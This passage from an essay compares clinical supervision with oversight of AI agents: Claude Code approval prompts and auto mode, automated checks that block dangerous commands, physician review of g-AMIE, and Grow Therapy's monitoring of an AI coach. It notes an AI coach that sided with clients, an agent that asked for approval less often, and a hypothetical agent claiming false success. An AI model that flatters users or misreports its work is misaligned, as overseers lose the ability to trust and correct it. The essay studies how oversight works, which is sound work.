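Permission prompts are different from questions that the model decides to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and people gradually stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate. Anthropic has changed the default for many customers.

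A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence of it. During a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

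Users facing these prompts are much like Tong's operator when she regards requests as a formality. A prompt that appears before nearly every command doesn't help the user tell whether a particular command is dangerous, so she relies on her experience that commands are usually safe. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them. Users also know what they want better than the agent does, and a plan lets them check whether the agent has understood it.

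Wu and colleagues found similar habits among the developers they surveyed, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). Even a reviewer who caught every error in the code could miss a command that deletes data or exposes a password, because such a command may leave no trace in the code.

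Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, either of which might lead them to both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

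Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an automated check on each action to allow safe ones and block risky ones. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In the experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have caught barely more than the check alone.

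Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the check would have blocked. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

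Experienced users already approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's earlier data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and intervening. That may be true, but users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and reviewers often miss errors even with the full record.

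Habitual approval can also teach an agent to ask too rarely. In Shukla and colleagues' test, Hedwig asked less often when a simulated developer approved at least 90% of its actions. A real user who approved 97% of prompts without reading them could have the same effect. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might reduce the problem. A clinical supervisor following the entrustment approach would want evidence that the trainee had done the work well, and an overseer could likewise base an agent's permissions on checked results.

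### Making a request worth reading

A request is more useful if the agent gives the reason for it. Suppose an agent is about to delete old records from a billing system and has found that 40 of them belong to customers with unpaid invoices. If it asks only for permission to run a deletion command, the overseer will probably approve. But if it names the 40 records, explains that it can't restore them and offers to move them elsewhere first, the overseer can check the list and choose. The trainees in Kennedy's study who made a plan before asking did something similar.

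The agent must also decide whether asking is worth the interruption. If a wrong deletion would take two working days (960 minutes) to repair, a five-minute interruption saves time on average as long as it has more than about a 0.5% chance of preventing one (5 ÷ 960). Asking has a downside beyond the lost five minutes, though, because each unnecessary request may make the overseer less likely to read the next one.

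## Does oversight improve results for patients and users?

Supervision may help patients, but the benefit is uncertain and probably small. A 2025 meta-analysis of therapy trials found slightly milder symptoms among patients whose therapists had received the supervision being tested, though chance could explain the difference. There is even less evidence on overseeing AI. In one study of an AI system that interviewed simulated patients, physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in about 7% of cases and made them worse in about 22%.

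### Therapists with and without supervision

The best support comes from *Clinical supervision* (Bambling, King and colleagues, 2006), a randomised trial of brief treatment for major depression. Each therapist received supervision focused on specific skills, supervision focused on the process of therapy, or no supervision. Patients reported their symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire.

Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, calculated the size of the effects from the scores of 103 patients.

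| Type of supervision | Advantage over no supervision, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.99 |
| Process | 0.76 | 0.28 to 1.24 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.50 means that the typical patient of a supervised therapist ended up less depressed than about 69% of the patients of unsupervised therapists. That would be a large benefit for a few hours of a supervisor's time. But the intervals are wide, so the true effect of skills supervision could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one standard deviation. The intervals also overlap too much for the trial to show which type of supervision works better.

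Snowdon and colleagues reviewed studies across the health professions, and three of the six that measured patients' health found an improvement. Besides Bambling's trial, two of the six concerned mental health. In one, patients with psychosis had milder symptoms when their nurses received supervision, but the study did not assign nurses at random. The other, a randomised trial with 385 patients, found that a special form of supervision for addiction counsellors made no difference to how many days patients stayed off drugs. The comparison group received ordinary supervision, so the result is weak evidence on whether supervision is better than none.

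Supervision improved what clinicians did more consistently than it improved patients' health. Twelve of 14 studies found that staff followed procedures better. In two of them, hospital teams reviewed their resuscitation attempts afterwards and got better at chest compressions. The odds of a good neurological outcome more than doubled among 119 children (odds ratio 2.47, interval 1.05 to 5.78) but did not change among 746 adults (odds ratio 1.02). A supervisor who sees staff following a procedure more closely therefore can't assume their patients are doing better.

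### Closer supervision on a hospital ward

Most supervisors and overseers have to decide how much to supervise, not whether to. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) compared two levels of supervision over nine months at a large teaching hospital. Twenty-two attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for the patients, worked at both levels in random order. At the higher level they joined the trainees' daily rounds of patients already on the ward, and at the lower level they stayed away from these rounds but remained available.

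| | Attending available | Attending on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time interns spent speaking on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

The error rate was 15% lower when attendings joined the rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .21). Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial for other doctors, concluded that an attending's presence on rounds "does not improve patient safety". The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the trial was too imprecise to confirm or rule out a 15% reduction in errors, which would matter to patients. Ciarkowski also notes that the hospital's training programme emphasises independence, so closer supervision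 might have a different effect elsewhere.

Every attending thought the care was good when they had joined the rounds. They may have been right, but people tend to think well of work they have helped with, and the measured difference in errors was much less clear. An overseer of an AI agent should also be wary of judging her oversight by how much better the work seems when she is involved, though this is an inference from one hospital trial.

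Extra supervision may help more when a mistake does immediate harm. Snowdon and colleagues cite an earlier review that linked supervision to fewer deaths and other adverse outcomes in surgery and other risky procedures. A surgeon standing beside a trainee can take over before an injury occurs, while an attending on a morning round mostly hears about decisions that can wait an hour.

### What the therapy trials show together

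In *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025) combined the controlled trials for the first time. They found 32 studies of supervision but could use only seven trials to estimate its effect on patients' symptoms. They estimated that supervision reduced symptoms by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 0.48 to no effect, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

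Part of the problem is that several trials compared two similar kinds of supervision, such as live comments on a screen that only the therapist can see and a discussion of the video afterwards. If both help equally, the measured difference will be zero. When Schreyer and colleagues looked only at comparisons of supervision with no supervision, therapists showed large gains in competence (0.95) and in their working relationships with patients (1.12), though these results come from only three and four comparisons. The effect on patients' symptoms barely changed (0.28) and was still not significant.

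Research has had trouble showing that better therapists have healthier patients. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients' outcomes were related to neither the therapist's competence nor adherence, meaning how closely the therapist used the prescribed techniques. A later meta-analysis, with seven trials for each measure, found a small link for competence and none for adherence. In Bambling's trial, adherence was also unrelated to the improvement in symptoms, so the supervised therapists' patients apparently benefited for some other reason.

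Two of the trials illustrate how hard it is to isolate the effect of supervision:

- One trial assigned patients, not therapists, to supervision. Each therapist discussed some patients with a supervisor and not others. Anything the therapist learned could also have helped the patients who were never discussed, which would hide the benefit.
- Another trial added recordings of sessions to the consultations. Compared with no supervision, this version had almost no effect on symptoms. Its researchers thought that listening to the recordings had used up time for discussing the cases.

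The second trial suggests that seeing more of the record doesn't always lead to better results. Recordings can correct a therapist's account, but a supervisor who spends part of a one-hour session listening to them has less time for other things.

### When every supervisor gets similar results

Other studies have measured how much client outcomes depend on who the supervisor is. In Rousmaniere and colleagues' analysis of 6,521 clients seen by 175 therapists under 23 supervisors, differences between supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice* repeated the analysis at a university counselling centre with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors, and the figure was again under 1%.

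The calculation works by dividing up the variance, which measures how widely outcomes are spread. Some of the spread lies between clients of the same therapist, some between therapists with the same supervisor, and some between supervisors:

supervisors' share = variance between supervisors ÷ total variance

These studies did not test whether supervision helps clients, because neither included a group of therapists who worked without it. Clients in the second study improved by an average of 7.91 points on a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily functioning. Suppose they would have improved by five points without supervision, and every supervisor added about three. All supervisors would then have the same average, so their share of the variance would be zero, even though supervision had produced more than a third of the improvement.

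Supervisors could also matter to clients even if they accounted for only 1% of the variance in outcomes. Clients whose supervisor was one standard deviation better than average would then do 0.1 standard deviations better than average (√0.01). The gap between clients of a supervisor one standard deviation above average and clients of one equally far below would be 0.2 standard deviations, not far below the estimated effect of supervision in the meta-analysis.

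The findings are evidence against the idea that some supervisors at these centres had a much better method than their colleagues. The supervisors may all have worked in much the same way, for example by relying mainly on what therapists told them.

A company that compares people overseeing AI agents could make the same mistake. If all of its overseers get similar results, the comparison can't show whether any of them are useful. The company would learn more by giving less review to a random selection of low-risk tasks and comparing the results with those of other low-risk tasks.

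### Asking patients how they are

Outcome monitoring gives a supervisor information that does not pass through the clinician. In a common version, patients fill in a short questionnaire about their symptoms before each session. Software compares their scores with the progress expected of someone who began treatment in a similar state, and alerts the therapist if a patient falls well behind. Patients can misjudge or hide their symptoms, but their answers don't depend on what the therapist noticed, remembered or chose to report.

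Therapists often feel they don't need the questionnaires. *Do we know when our clients get worse* reports that a common answer when researchers ask is "I know when my clients are worse". Hannan and colleagues tested that confidence in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), which compares the questionnaires to the lab tests used in other branches of medicine. According to *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, therapists expected three of 550 patients to get worse, but 40 did.

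Even if all three predictions of deterioration were right, the therapists missed at least 37 of the 40 patients who got worse. About 93% of their predictions that a patient would not get worse were correct, because most patients don't. A therapist who never expected anyone to deteriorate would be right nearly all the time and would have little reason to doubt her judgement. The same is true of an overseer who always expects success from an agent that usually succeeds.

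Hannan and colleagues report that formal monitoring identified all of the patients who deteriorated. Its usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raised. In the part of the study that used questionnaires, 36 of 492 patients got worse. If the software flagged all 36 and also a fifth of the others, it would raise about 127 alarms, of which only 28% would be correct. That could still be worthwhile, because a false alarm may take only a few minutes of conversation about how treatment is going.

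Researchers have tested monitoring far more thoroughly than supervision. Barkham, de Jong and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 58 studies, 49 of them drawn from randomised trials. Giving therapists feedback on their patients' progress reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.20. This means the typical patient whose therapist received feedback did better than about 56% of patients whose therapists did not. Among patients who were not progressing as expected, the reduction was 0.17 standard deviations.

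The effect is small, but we can be more confident in it than in the estimate for supervision. Many of these trials may also understate the effect if the same therapist treated patients with and without feedback and applied what she learned to both groups. Delgadillo, Nissen-Lie and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of therapists' professional characteristics as moderators*, used data from a trial that reduced this problem by assigning therapists, rather than patients, to feedback.

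A therapist who learns that a patient is getting worse may still not know why or what to do. Therapists also have reasons to continue a treatment that isn't working. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* mentions that they may not want to disappoint the patient or admit that the treatment has not brought enough change. If the therapist doesn't raise the question of whether to continue, a supervisor who sees the patient's scores could.

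An AI agent's overseer could monitor outcomes in a similar way, though the therapy trials did not test this. If an agent handles refunds, she could count how many customers write again about the same refund within a week. If the count rose, she would know that something was wrong even if the agent claimed success in every final report. But customers would already have had a bad experience by then, and she would still need the log to find the cause.

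### A physician reviews an AI's consultation

The 2025 study of g-AMIE, the system that interviews patients and then drafts notes for a physician, shows in unusual detail what a reviewer adds. For each of 60 cases, Vedadi and colleagues had one actor play the patient in three consultations, one each with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or advice.

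Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed and edited the notes and draft messages without knowing who had done the interview. Other physicians used the correct diagnosis for each case to judge both the original and the edited notes.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about warning signs on a prepared list | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
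| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Final result was of good overall quality | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The final results were best when g-AMIE had done the interview, mainly because its work was already better before review. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent physicians judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their most common objection was to the editing.

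The reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, so it would be too simple to say that they did harm. Many of their edits just shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis. A colleague might find the shorter note more useful, but someone scoring the quality of the diagnosis might mark it down. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that reviewers and judges had different readers in mind, including patients, other doctors and insurers. The diagnosis was also usually right already, so reviewers had less to fix.

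The reviewers could do less about questions that nobody had asked the patient, because even the full transcript did not contain the answers. Every group failed to cover many of the listed warning signs, although a good clinician would not need to ask about all of them. In interviews afterwards, several reviewers said they had wanted to contact the patient directly, but the software only let them do so by sending the whole case for a follow-up.

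Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text message. That comparison uses times from an earlier study, so differences between the two studies could explain some of the time saved. Reviewers also found the work mentally tiring.

Vedadi and colleagues measured the quality of interviews, notes and decisions. Because the patients were actors, the study could not measure whether anyone recovered sooner, suffered a delayed diagnosis or ignored the advice. It also did not include a group of physicians practising as usual, and neither human group had trained for the unfamiliar restrictions.

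### Monitoring 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, has an AI coach that talks to clients between therapy sessions. The company chose not to have clinicians review everything the AI produced. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months. The paper does not name the underlying models. The system has three layers, much like the three levels proposed in *Alignment Plausibility*.

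Before release, psychologists wrote instructions that let the coach help clients practise skills but not diagnose, discuss changes in medication or handle a crisis. They then tested the coach on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more than his prescribed dose, which tests whether the coach notices danger in a conversation that seems routine.

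During the conversation, a second language model checks each client message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. When the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows the client a crisis line, and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

After each conversation, another model scores it for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians then read a selection. They give priority to safety events, sample low-scoring and very long conversations more heavily, and include a random sample of conversations that raised no concern.

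The clinicians' reviews led to useful changes. The clinicians found that the software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. They also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in disputes. The coach retained so much of the client's earlier account that it increasingly adopted the client's view. The company shortened the coach's memory, and the scores for this problem improved. The cause was easier to find by looking for a pattern across many conversations than it would have been from any single one.

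Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the software had flagged as in the rest. The flags were therefore informative, but they may still have missed most of the poor conversations. If the software flagged 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and clinicians judged 20% of those and 5% of the others to be poor, there would be 20 poor conversations among the flagged ones and 45 among the unflagged. With a fourfold difference, the software would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues do not report what share the software flagged or how many conversations clinicians read.

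A language model judged that clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations and expressed more motivation in 64.9%. There was no comparison group, and people who start a conversation upset may calm down whatever the coach says. A coach might also leave clients feeling more hopeful by agreeing with everything, which the clinicians had caught this one doing.

The study did not measure clients' symptoms or how often the system missed a crisis. Missed crises would be hard to find because the system raised no alarm. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a missed crisis, there would be about 35 in the whole set, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including any. The company could look for them in other records, such as therapists' reports of emergencies between sessions. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy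 and a fourth advises it, so an outside evaluation would be valuable.

### Does "clinician in the loop" ask too much?

Scult and colleagues argue that the common proposal to have a clinician approve everything an AI system says to a patient is unsafe as well as impractical, because reviewers lose vigilance when errors are rare. In research they cite, even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. A clinician may therefore miss the one conversation in hundreds that matters, even though everyone expected the clinician to catch it. Scult and colleagues would rather have software choose which cases to review and clinicians improve the system as a whole.

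The case for individual review rests partly on responsibility. Vedadi and colleagues point out that giving a diagnosis or treatment plan is a regulated act, for which a licensed professional must remain accountable. Software can flag a conversation but can't hold a licence or answer to a patient who has been harmed. Some services do review everything. At the French health company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from a medical chatbot within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. The service excludes high-risk conversations, and its growth depends on how many doctors are available.

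The vigilance argument is also weaker when errors are common, because a physician who finds something to correct in almost every case is not waiting for a rare event. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study thought about 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed a clinically significant change. But the study's results also show that a physician's edits may not help, so replacing passive watching with active review does not guarantee better decisions.

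Grow Therapy's approach also leaves some pressure on individual therapists. A therapist who receives an alert must decide whether the client can safely go back to the coach, and may not have read any of the client's earlier conversations with it. The company has more than 25,000 therapists, and over half have at least one client who uses the coach. If something goes wrong without an alert, the client may reasonably ask why the therapist didn't read the conversation when they could have.

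The two approaches suit different decisions. A physician approves a diagnosis once per case, with serious consequences and something definite to judge. A coaching conversation contains dozens of replies, most of them harmless, and the damage may come from a pattern that isn't visible in any single reply. Reading every diagnosis and sampling the conversations is sensible, but neither study compared this arrangement with an alternative. A fair test would randomly assign similar clinics to full review or to review of flagged and sampled cases, then compare patients' symptoms and the number of emergencies each system missed.
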